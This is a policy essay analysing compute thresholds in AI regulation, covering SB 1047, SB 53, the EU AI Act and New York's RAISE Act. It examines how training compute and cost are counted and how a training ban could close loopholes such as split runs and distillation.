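The fullest criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, and the company turned her essay into a guide for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. She complains that none of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. This is a little unfair to the Commission, which had said which models it wanted to cover. But nobody has shown that a model's risk changes at either number. More than a year later, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) still called it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

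Hooker's main argument is that compute is only loosely related to performance, and that the relationship is weakening. Better data and training methods let small models beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But her examples compare parameters, and a small model trained on far more data can use as much compute as a large one. The examples also concern models well below the frontier, so they show that compute is a poor way to rank mid-sized models without showing that a small model can match the best models of its time.

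Hooker's stronger argument is that compute is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as compute grows, but they have a poor record of forecasting which abilities will appear at which scale. If nobody can predict what a model trained with 10^26 operations will be able to do, regulators cannot know that 10^26 is the right threshold. Hooker also points out that some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised data, get worse with size but appear in models far below either threshold.

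Developers can also improve a model without much more training by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. On those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. At the upper end, it would match a model above the American threshold even though its own training compute was a tenth of that threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, which lets a developer get a comparable model with much less compute.

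Governor Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of setting. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so he may have objected less to the threshold than to the requirements SB 1047 attached to it.

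Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that changes every year to cover a certain percentile of newly released models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This might work for reporting duties, but it would be close to useless as the limit in a ban, because developers could not know before training where the percentile would fall. They would also stop releasing the larger models that the regulator would need to calculate it.

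### The reply that compute is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They argue that compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risk. Each link is imperfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They still defend using it because regulators must choose which models to examine before examining them. A developer knows its training compute in advance, and a cloud company can check the total without seeing the model or its data. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without changing much else, but it cannot cut the compute without making the model worse unless it finds a better algorithm.

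On this view, a compute threshold picks out the models that need tests and risk assessments. The results determine which safety measures the developer must take, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless can drop the precautions. Heim and Koessler were defending an idea that their own institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had promoted early on. But they insist that compute should "only" be an initial filter.

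Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because these have consistently been the best language models, even though some small models beat some large ones. This answers much of Hooker's criticism where the law requires only reports and tests, because misclassifying a model then does fairly little harm, apart from creating the false sense of security that worried Newsom.

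### When the number is the whole prohibition

A training ban would leave no model to test in the second stage, so the compute threshold alone would decide what is prohibited. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be. By that standard, a ban is the worst use of a compute threshold. SB 1047's supporters also distanced themselves from a ban. The Assembly committee assured critics that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold".

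Two of Heim and Koessler's qualifications are more helpful to a ban. They accept precautions based on compute alone if developers can drop them when tests show they are unnecessary, and they have fewer reservations about a threshold so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. A pause at the frontier would be temporary and would affect few companies. But developers have to test a model to show that the precautions are unnecessary, and they couldn't test a model that a ban had stopped them from training. The evidence for lifting a ban would have to come from elsewhere, such as research on existing models or better methods of control.

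Part of the first-filter argument becomes stronger under a ban, because a ban needs a measure that is available before training. A ban's supporters can argue that nobody can tell in advance which larger models will be dangerous, and that one mistake could be irreversible. They don't need to claim that every model above 10^26 is dangerous, which would be hard to believe now that companies sell such models. Hooker's evidence of failed predictions supports their argument, although she uses it to argue against thresholds. Legislatures accept crude limits elsewhere for similar reasons. For example, a driver who speeds on an empty road gets a fine despite probably endangering nobody. But a driver loses only a few minutes by obeying the limit, while an AI company might lose its next product, so a legislature would need much better reasons for the compute threshold it chooses.

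EO 14110, the AI Act and the Californian texts do not supply those reasons. Their drafters chose numbers for deciding whom to question, so a ban that copied 10^26 would need its own justification. Experience is probably the most defensible basis. If people have used models up to a certain size for a year or two without catastrophe, the legislature can set the limit just above that size because anything larger is unknown. The Commission reasoned in a similar way when it pointed to GPT-4, but it was deciding which existing models to examine, whereas a ban would forbid future ones.

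A ban could also restore some of the second stage by letting a regulator authorise particular runs above the limit. Officials would have to judge the planned model from its purpose, its training data and tests on smaller versions. That evidence might be enough for a large model that only forecasts the weather. With a general language model, officials would have to make the kind of prediction that Hooker shows researchers are bad at, so a cautious regulator would probably refuse nearly every application.

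## Which computation counts toward the total?

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, the large first run in which a language model learns to predict text. It then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold of 10^26, although pre-training alone is 20 per cent below it.

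Until recently, the training stages after pre-training used too little compute to matter. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations to fine-tune its 405B model on example answers, about 1 per cent of what it used for pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, the study estimates that these later stages made up roughly a fifth of the total.

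### Four wordings

EO 14110 covered models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but did not explain which operations counted. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so officials would probably have counted it as training. It is harder to guess whether they would have counted the operations another model used to generate training data.

SB 53 repeats those three words and adds that the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The model in the example therefore has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model.

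The EU's presumption depends on the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111 includes computation from activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The example passes 10^25 an eighth of the way through pre-training, so its later stages don't affect whether the presumption applies.

SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model if the work also cost enough.

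| Computation | EO 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Probably counts | Disputed if the original model is not covered | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Counts, including discarded data |
| Training all the models that go into a merged model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Counts |
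| Training the larger model used in distillation | Probably does not count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count | Does not count |
| Operations on whole numbers | Count | Count | Count | Not mentioned |

### Would SB 1047 have covered the example?

On a narrow reading, SB 1047 would never have covered the model in the example. Pre-training used 8 × 10^25 operations, so the model was not covered when that stage ended. The reinforcement learning used exactly the amount in the fine-tuning clause, but that clause applies only to fine-tuning "a covered model". On this reading, a developer could have stopped pre-training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and then continued training indefinitely by calling the rest fine-tuning.

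The bill's definitions also support a broader reading. They define fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model, or a derivative of one, by exposing it to additional data, so further work on a model that is not covered cannot be fine-tuning in the bill's sense. That work still adjusts the weights, and the bill defined a weight as a number that is "adjusted through training". On this reading, the reinforcement learning would be more training, and the general clause would apply to all 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

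The broad reading makes the fine-tuning clause almost redundant. If all earlier computation counted, every fine-tuned copy of a covered model would already be above 10^26 operations. The bill would not have needed a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25, or a category of "derivatives" for more lightly tuned copies. Supporters of the broad reading could answer that the general clause counts only the computation one developer does before finishing its own model, and that the fine-tuning clause covers later changes. That would be a sensible rule, but it isn't stated in the bill. A civil court might have accepted it anyway because the narrow reading is so easy to exploit. In a criminal case, a judge who still had doubts would have to choose the narrow reading.

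### What the EU counts and leaves out

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they generate synthetic data for training and keep it private, they must count the computation used to generate all of it, including any data they discard. For example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ten.

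Generating data can take far more computation than training on it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on that move. Counting only the operations that adjusted its weights would leave out more than 99 per cent of the computation.

Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure, and it can change the result in the example. Suppose the model generates four answers for every one that the developer uses to adjust the weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so for answers of equal length, generation would use about eight operations for every six used in training. If only the operations that adjust weights counted, the 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement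 learning would fall to 1.3 × 10^25, and the model's total would be 9.3 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the answers, but a ban should include it explicitly.

The Commission excludes computation for evaluations and red-teaming because it does not make the model more capable. It also excludes research that only teaches the developer's staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass, and the Commission does not count this recomputation. Recalculating everything raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A run that comes to 7.6 × 10^25 operations under the Commission's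 rule could therefore involve just over 10^26 on the chips, and the American texts do not make clear which figure counts toward their thresholds.

The compute used to generate synthetic data is also exempt if anyone can download the data, since a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data. Under a ban, a developer could exploit this exemption by spending 5 × 10^25 operations to generate excellent training data, publishing it, and then training on it with another 9 × 10^25. Companies normally would not want to give such data to their rivals, but they might be glad to share the work if the same law restricted them all. A ban should count the compute used to generate data toward the total of whoever produced it, whether or not they publish it, and exempt only people who find it later.

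### Distillation, merged models and abandoned runs

In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, is used to train a smaller one, called the student. During the Commission's consultation, FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, complained that it was unclear how far distillation counted. It pointed to Llama 4 Behemoth, a huge model that it said Meta had built specifically to teach other models. The final guidelines exclude the computation that trained the teacher from the student's total. Running the teacher to produce private training targets still seems to count, because it contributes to the student's capabilities.

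Running the teacher model can take more computation than training the student. If a developer uses a teacher with 405 billion parameters to train a student with 8 billion on 15 trillion tokens, training the student takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. Running the teacher over the same tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which alone would put the student above the EU threshold. SB 53's counting rule does not mention the teacher, so a court could well count only the operations used to train the student.

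A ban should probably follow the EU on both points. If the teacher's own training counted, nobody could distil even a tiny model from one already above the limit. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 took a middle course, covering models distilled from frontier models only if the distilled model cost more than a set amount. But if the teacher's training doesn't count, a developer could train one model just below the limit, use it to teach a second of the same size, and use the second to teach a third. None of the earlier models' training would count toward the third model's total, though it is unclear how much capability such a chain would add.

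Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Erben and colleagues note that merging parallel branches of a training run is already standard at some companies. The EU adds up the computation behind all the weights, so a model merged from two models of 6 × 10^25 operations each counts as 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, so a literal reader could conclude that the merged model's total is barely above 6 × 10^25. If the models are branches of the same base model, the computation for the base should count once. With a base of 8 × 10^25 and two branches of 1.5 × 10^25 each, the total is then 1.1 × 10^26, while counting the base in each branch would give 1.9 × 10^26.

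Abandoned runs leave no trace in the final model. If a developer deletes two failed models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each before training a new one, the failed runs should not count toward the new model's total, and none of the four instruments clearly requires them to. The Commission's exemption for lessons learned by humans also supports excluding them. But a ban has to cover a failed run that passes the limit by itself. A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and then deletes it has still broken the law, and an inspector may have only the developer's word that it deleted every copy.

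### When another company trained the parent

Under the EU's rules, if a developer builds on the weights of a model that another company has released, the original model's computation counts toward the new model's total. The European Commission normally treats the company that modifies a model as its provider, the party that owes the duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

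The rule uses a fraction because adding the same amount of data takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. The European Commission believed that few modifications reached a third in 2025. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, since most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's obligations.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a second company modifies it with another 2.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is normally not the provider, and the first company never trained a model above the threshold. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission can depart from it, and the Commission can also designate individual models.

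SB 53 has a similar gap, because it covers only a developer that itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If one company does the pre-training in the example and another does the reinforcement learning, the finished model's training exceeds 10^26 operations, but on the most natural reading neither company has used that much. No one would then have to publish a transparency report.

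Under a ban, companies could exploit either gap. If each company may add a third of the computation already used to train the model it receives, three companies working in turn could take a model from 9 × 10^25 operations to 2.1 × 10^26. Each new owner of the weights should therefore add its computation to the previous owner's total, and whoever takes the total past the limit should be responsible. Companies that release weights would have to publish the total with them. A developer that received weights without a total could still have a small fixed allowance, similar to the Commission's fallback.

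Under a strict running total, any further training of a model already above the limit when the ban begins would be illegal, even a small update to correct a dangerous flaw. A ban could avoid this with a separate fine-tuning threshold, like the one in SB 1047, that lets developers add a fixed amount of compute to each existing model, counted across all later updates and all companies. SB 1047's figure of 3 × 10^25 operations would be too high, since it is nearly as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

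### Whole numbers and small numbers

Neither the AI Act nor the European Commission's guidelines mention whole-number arithmetic. Some chips can run models with whole numbers, so a developer could generate its training data that way and argue that the work adds nothing to the total. The American texts include whole-number operations, but their wording, read literally, is too broad, because computers constantly use whole numbers to keep track of positions in memory. A ban should count arithmetic on the model's weights, its data and the intermediate results, however the machine stores the numbers.

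Developers can also store each number less precisely. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision, and the American texts don't distinguish between precisions either. One advantage of this is that changing the format doesn't change the total calculated from parameters and tokens. But an inspector who estimates the total from chip hours and assumes 16-bit arithmetic will mistake an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations for one of 5 × 10^25.

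Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, lets a developer near the limit choose the format that gains the most from each operation, which will usually be the more precise one. Giving less weight to operations on lower-precision numbers would reward developers for moving to cruder formats and allow them more operations each time they learned to train with fewer bits. Equal counting is therefore safer for a ban.

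### Could a developer and an inspector apply these rules?

Developers can apply SB 53's rule in advance if they plan all their stages together. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training begins and to keep monitoring it throughout the model's life. Synthetic data makes this harder, because a company may generate data before it knows which model will use it. A ban can count the computation used to generate data toward a model's total only when someone trains the model on that data. Generating data would then never be an offence by itself, but the developer would need a record of how much computation went into each private dataset.

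Every exemption makes the total harder to verify. An inspector can tell from chip hours how much computation took place, but not whether it was for training, evaluation or a failed experiment. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring estimates from both the chips and the model's design, since a large gap between them may reveal computation that the developer left out. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared total. A new training method could also explain such performance, so it would justify an inspection but prove little. A ban could also cap the exemptions, for example by counting any evaluation computation beyond a tenth of the training total.

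Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. This is reasonable for a reporting duty, but in a ban at 10^26 operations it would allow a true total of up to 1.25 × 10^26. Their proposal for handling measurement error would suit a ban better. In a sample of 23 pairs of estimates, the chip-based and design-based figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they would use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). For Llama 3.1 405B, estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25 give about 4.3 × 10^25. If a statute prescribed this method, developers and prosecutors would get the same number, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

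The total number of operations does not change with chip prices, but the EU's list of exemptions can change. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and it has reserved the right to revise the list as technology develops. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and keeps formal enforcement for cases where these fail. Officials and providers can settle doubtful items through such discussions when the result is a duty to notify, but a ban would need its list in the statute or a formal regulation.

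### A clause against splitting runs

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers have long tried to avoid the report by making several smaller ones. Congress made it a separate offence to structure transactions to evade the report (31 U.S.C. § 5324). The rules also require a bank to add up the cash transactions it knows a person made there on the same day. This total applies whatever the person's motive, but it misses transactions spread over several days or banks, which the offence covers if they were meant to evade the report.

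In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, as well as that he meant to avoid the report, because Congress had required a "willful" violation. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him that it would have to report such a payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Court overturned his conviction, and Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring later that year.

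A training ban could use the same two parts. An automatic rule would count computation that reaches a model through inherited weights, merging or private synthetic data, regardless of who performed it or why. A separate offence would cover anyone who divides training between runs, companies or countries to evade the limit. The law should state that prosecutors must prove this purpose but need not prove that the defendant knew splitting was a crime. The automatic rule resembles the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, which a different part of the AI Act covers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the guidelines, split systems are assessed as a whole to prevent circumvention.

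Ten separate models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each are not equivalent to one model trained with 9 × 10^26, whereas ten cash deposits of $9,000 are worth the same as one of $90,000. The automatic rule should therefore count models separately until one contributes to another. A company has not split a training run if it trains one model for chemistry and another for translation, each below the limit, or if it stops training a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations because the limit is 10^26. To prove evasion, prosecutors would need evidence of a plan to combine the results, such as matching designs that make two models easy to merge, or a contract under which another company will continue the training.

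## What did SB 1047's training-cost test add, and would it hold up in a ban?

SB 1047 would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if those operations cost more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable assessment of that cost "using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", regardless of what it had actually paid. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index.

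The cost threshold was lower for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million at the market price when fine-tuning began.

### How "or" became "and"

The bill began without a cost test. In March 2024 it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The benchmark test would have brought more models under the bill over time, since developers keep finding ways to match earlier performance with less computation. The Senate passed the bill in May, 32 to 1. By early June Wiener had dropped the benchmark test and added the cost condition.

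Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* describes the town hall event where Wiener announced the condition. He wanted the bill to be "light touch" and to apply only to the very largest models. He also said he had rejected proposals to require a licence for training models above a certain size, because he did not want the government deciding which models people could train. When the bill passed in August, Fortune (2024) reported that he told critics the $100 million and $10 million limits would exempt most smaller startups.

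The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had wanted a stronger bill, was dismayed. He pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the old definition would have covered more models as methods improved, while the new one would cover fewer as computation became cheaper. He thought 10^26 operations would probably cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024. But he hoped the change would matter little in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than that, and a company spending less would only be repeating what others had already done.

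Opponents of the bill were not reassured either. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) wrote to Wiener that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. It pointed out that several had raised more than that from investors, but this does not show that any of them spent that much on the computation for one model. It also argued that as chips improved, the bill's thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. This was a fair worry about fine-tuning, which had no cost condition when the firm wrote. For newly trained models the opposite was true, because cheaper computation would have taken them out of the bill.

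Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, complained in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that nobody knew whether the cost of training included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback or the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. The bill counts only the cost of the "quantity of computing power", which excludes salaries and purchased data. But it does not specify which earlier runs count, so a developer would have had to resolve any uncertainty about the number of operations before calculating their cost.

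### What 10^26 operations cost

An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. The bill covers the model only if training costs more than $100 million, which for this run means more than about $1.42 per chip-hour. At $2 an hour the run costs $140 million and the model is covered, but at $1.40 it costs $98 million and the same model is not.

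| Price of an H100 hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute above which SB 1047 applies |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $211 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $98 million | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 |

Above $1.42 an hour, every run that passes the compute threshold also passes the cost test, so the cost test excludes nothing. Below that price, the cost test alone decides which runs are covered. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told its clients to watch the dollar figure, because it was fixed in the statute, while a state agency could adjust the number of operations. Indexing the dollar figure to inflation would have raised the cost threshold while computation was getting cheaper. After two years of 3 per cent inflation, a run exactly at the compute threshold would have fallen outside the definition once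 the price dropped below $1.51 an hour, instead of $1.42.

These figures all assume 40 per cent utilisation. At 50 per cent, the run takes 56 million chip-hours. At $1.60 per chip-hour, one developer could assume 40 per cent and calculate a cost of $112 million, while another could assume 50 per cent and calculate $90 million for the same number of operations, and both could call their assumptions reasonable.

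A newer chip usually rents for more per hour but does more work per dollar. Suppose one is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and rents for $3 an hour. It would perform 10^26 operations in 28 million hours, for $84 million, while H100s at $2 an hour would cost $140 million. SB 1047 does not specify whether the developer should use the price of the chips it trains on or a market average. The ambiguity was already a problem in 2024. Mowshowitz quotes rough estimates by Jack Clark of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

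### Whose price, and on which day?

Cloud companies charge more per hour on demand than under a long contract. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour on demand and $1.35 under contract, 10^26 operations cost $176 million at the on-demand rate and $95 million at the contract rate. SB 1047 named no price index and no official to publish one, so the developer would have chosen which offers to average.

Using market prices would have prevented companies from escaping the bill by owning their chips. If companies could have counted only their own electricity and repairs, the largest might have reported the lowest costs. But a company that designs chips and never rents them out has no market price to use. It would have to compare its chip with one that others rent, and a comparison based on peak speed may give a different answer from one based on training a real model. Some of the largest developers also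 own cloud businesses, so they would have helped set the price used to decide whether the law covered them.

Using prices from the start of training suited SB 1047 because its duties began before training. A developer needed to know on the first day whether it had to have a safety protocol, and a later fall in prices could not release it. But this also meant that two companies could train identical models and only one would be covered. If one started in March at $1.45 an hour, its cost would be $102 million, while a competitor that started in June at $1.40 would have a cost of $98 million. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), with signatories from several free-market groups, called this result "nonsensical". The letter is right that the treatment was unequal, but it exaggerates when it says the first company would be regulated "in perpetuity".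 The yearly statement of compliance, for example, was due only while the model or its derivatives remained in use. The letter also warned that officials would have an incentive to search companies' finances for models that should have been covered.

The start of training is also easy to manipulate. A developer who expects compute prices to rise can run a small first stage early and argue that the price at that time applies to all the training that follows.

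### The $10 million condition

The fine-tuning rule changed twice in the summer of 2024. Under the early June version, a company that fine-tuned a model with more than a quarter of the original training compute became responsible for the result. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead, with no cost condition. The a16z letter objected to this on 2 August, and amendments of 15 August added a $10 million cost condition.

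Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the $10 million threshold was meant to protect people who build on openly released models. It mainly guarded against an agency later lowering the compute threshold. No agency could change that amount, so anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would never have obligations as a developer. At the time, it made almost no difference to which fine-tuned models were covered, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost $42 million on H100s at $2 an hour. The hourly price would have had to fall to 47 cents before the $10 million mattered.

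The bill also used the $10 million threshold to define a covered model's "derivatives", the copies for which the original developer kept some responsibility. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although an exact copy was a derivative. This looks like a mistake, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

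Cost is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI as saying that OpenAI's models start to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee took to be about 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. For a model trained with 10^26 operations on that much data, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would take about an hour on one H100 and cost about $2. Such brief fine-tuning probably adds few abilities, but it may be enough to change which tasks a model will do.

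### New York tries the test and drops it

New York's legislature used a similar test in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included models made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model whose own compute cost was above $5 million. On H100s at $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation rule could cover a model trained with about 1/28 of the 10^26 threshold.

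The test's reach would have depended on which expenses count towards the smaller model's cost. For the 8-billion-parameter student and 405-billion-parameter teacher described earlier, training the student costs about $1 million at the same price and utilisation, and running the teacher costs about $17 million. If only the student's training counts, the student is exempt.

The clause had two further weaknesses. It covered only models distilled directly from a frontier model as defined in the first part, so a company could distil one model, then distil a second from that, and the second would not be covered. The act's duties also fell only on "large developers", who according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Anyone who had trained a model under the first part had already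 spent that much, but a company that only distilled models at $6 million each would have had to make 17 before the act applied.

In a ban, the definition of distillation would cause more trouble than the cost figures. The bill as introduced in the New York State Senate required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A developer cannot know before training whether the smaller model will meet that test, and a court could reasonably ask how similar the capabilities must be.

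Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, describes a frontier model under the amended act as a foundation model defined by its computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scope identical to that of SB 53, apart from a few qualifiers. The cost test and the distillation clause therefore appear to have been removed. Instead, which developers have the fuller duties depends on their revenue, as in SB 53.

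This is weak evidence that the cost test had failed, since nobody had yet had to apply it. According to the National Law Review, Hochul wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", and California had already left the test out of SB 53. But both states found that they could protect small companies without calculating the cost of each training run.

### A price inside a prohibition

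Wiener's reason for the cost test does not apply to a ban. A startup may need relief from audits and safety protocols because it cannot afford the staff to handle them. But if a ban is meant to stop anyone from making a model above a certain size, a company that can make one for $80 million is as much of a concern as one that needs $140 million.

Because the test requires both conditions to be met, a ban based on it would also loosen as computing became cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $140 million when the ban begins and the price halves every two years. A developer could lawfully use up to 1.4 × 10^26 operations after two years, 2.9 × 10^26 after four and 5.7 × 10^26 after six, even before any adjustment for inflation. The ban might speed this up, because companies that can no longer train their largest models need fewer chips, and lower demand reduces rental prices. Under a ban,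 a developer with cheap chips could also be the first to train a model that large, so Mowshowitz's reassurance that somebody else would already have trained a bigger one would no longer apply.

Joining the conditions with "or" would create the opposite problem. If a shortage pushed the price of an H100 hour to $3, $100 million would buy only 4.7 × 10^25 operations, so runs at less than half the compute limit would become crimes. In an agreement between countries, exchange rates and local chip prices would also move the limit.

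The words "as reasonably assessed by the developer" would make prosecution difficult. To convict, prosecutors would have to show that no reasonable developer could have put the cost at $100 million or less. A company that wrote down an estimate of $90 million before training, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and a defensible compute price, would be very hard to convict even if the prosecution's expert estimated $112 million. Removing those words would let the court decide the cost, but the developer could not be sure beforehand what the court would find. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if the number of operations is accurate to within 30 per cent and the price to within 20 per cent, a run estimated at $100 million could have cost anything from $56 million to $156 million.

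If the government published an official price for compute every quarter, and the ban fixed the utilisation to assume, developers would know when they began training whether a run was under the limit, and the price would be easy to prove. But the cost limit would then amount to a limit on operations that changes every quarter. If the legislature wants the limit to change, it can write the limit in operations and set a date for each change.

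A minimum cost for fine-tuning would also encourage companies to split the work. Ten companies could each spend $9 million on the same model in turn, which at $2 an hour would add 6.4 × 10^25 operations without any of them reaching $10 million. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from coordinating their fine-tuning in this way. That is plausible in a civil case, but a criminal ban would need a rule against it in the statute.

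### Invoices and fines

An advantage of measuring money instead of operations is that other people keep records of it. Cloud companies bill their customers, banks transfer the payments, and accountants check both sets of books, all without needing to understand the model. SB 1047's cost test made little use of these records. An inspector would have had to find out how many chip-hours a run took and then multiply them by a market price, and the chip-hours alone already give a good estimate of the operations.

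Payment records would be more useful for finding training runs than for defining which runs are banned. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to record the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, along with the means and source of payment, and to keep records of their own compliance for seven years. A ban could add a duty to report every compute contract above, say, $20 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 1.4 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of 10^26. If prices fell, the legislature would need to lower the reporting threshold, but until it did, the worst result would be a missed report, and the training itself would still be illegal. Developers with their own chips would have no such contracts, so inspectors would need records of their chip purchases and electricity bills instead.

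Cost could also set the size of a fine. SB 1047 based its penalties of up to 10 and 30 per cent on the market price of the training compute. An earlier version had used the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. Mowshowitz preferred market prices because they prevented "Hollywood Accounting", in which a company arranges its books to suit itself. The final penalty clause also left out the developer's own assessment, so a court could have decided the price. With estimates of $90 million and $112 million for the same run, a 10 per cent fine would be $9 million or about $11 million, and the disagreement would change the fine but not the verdict.

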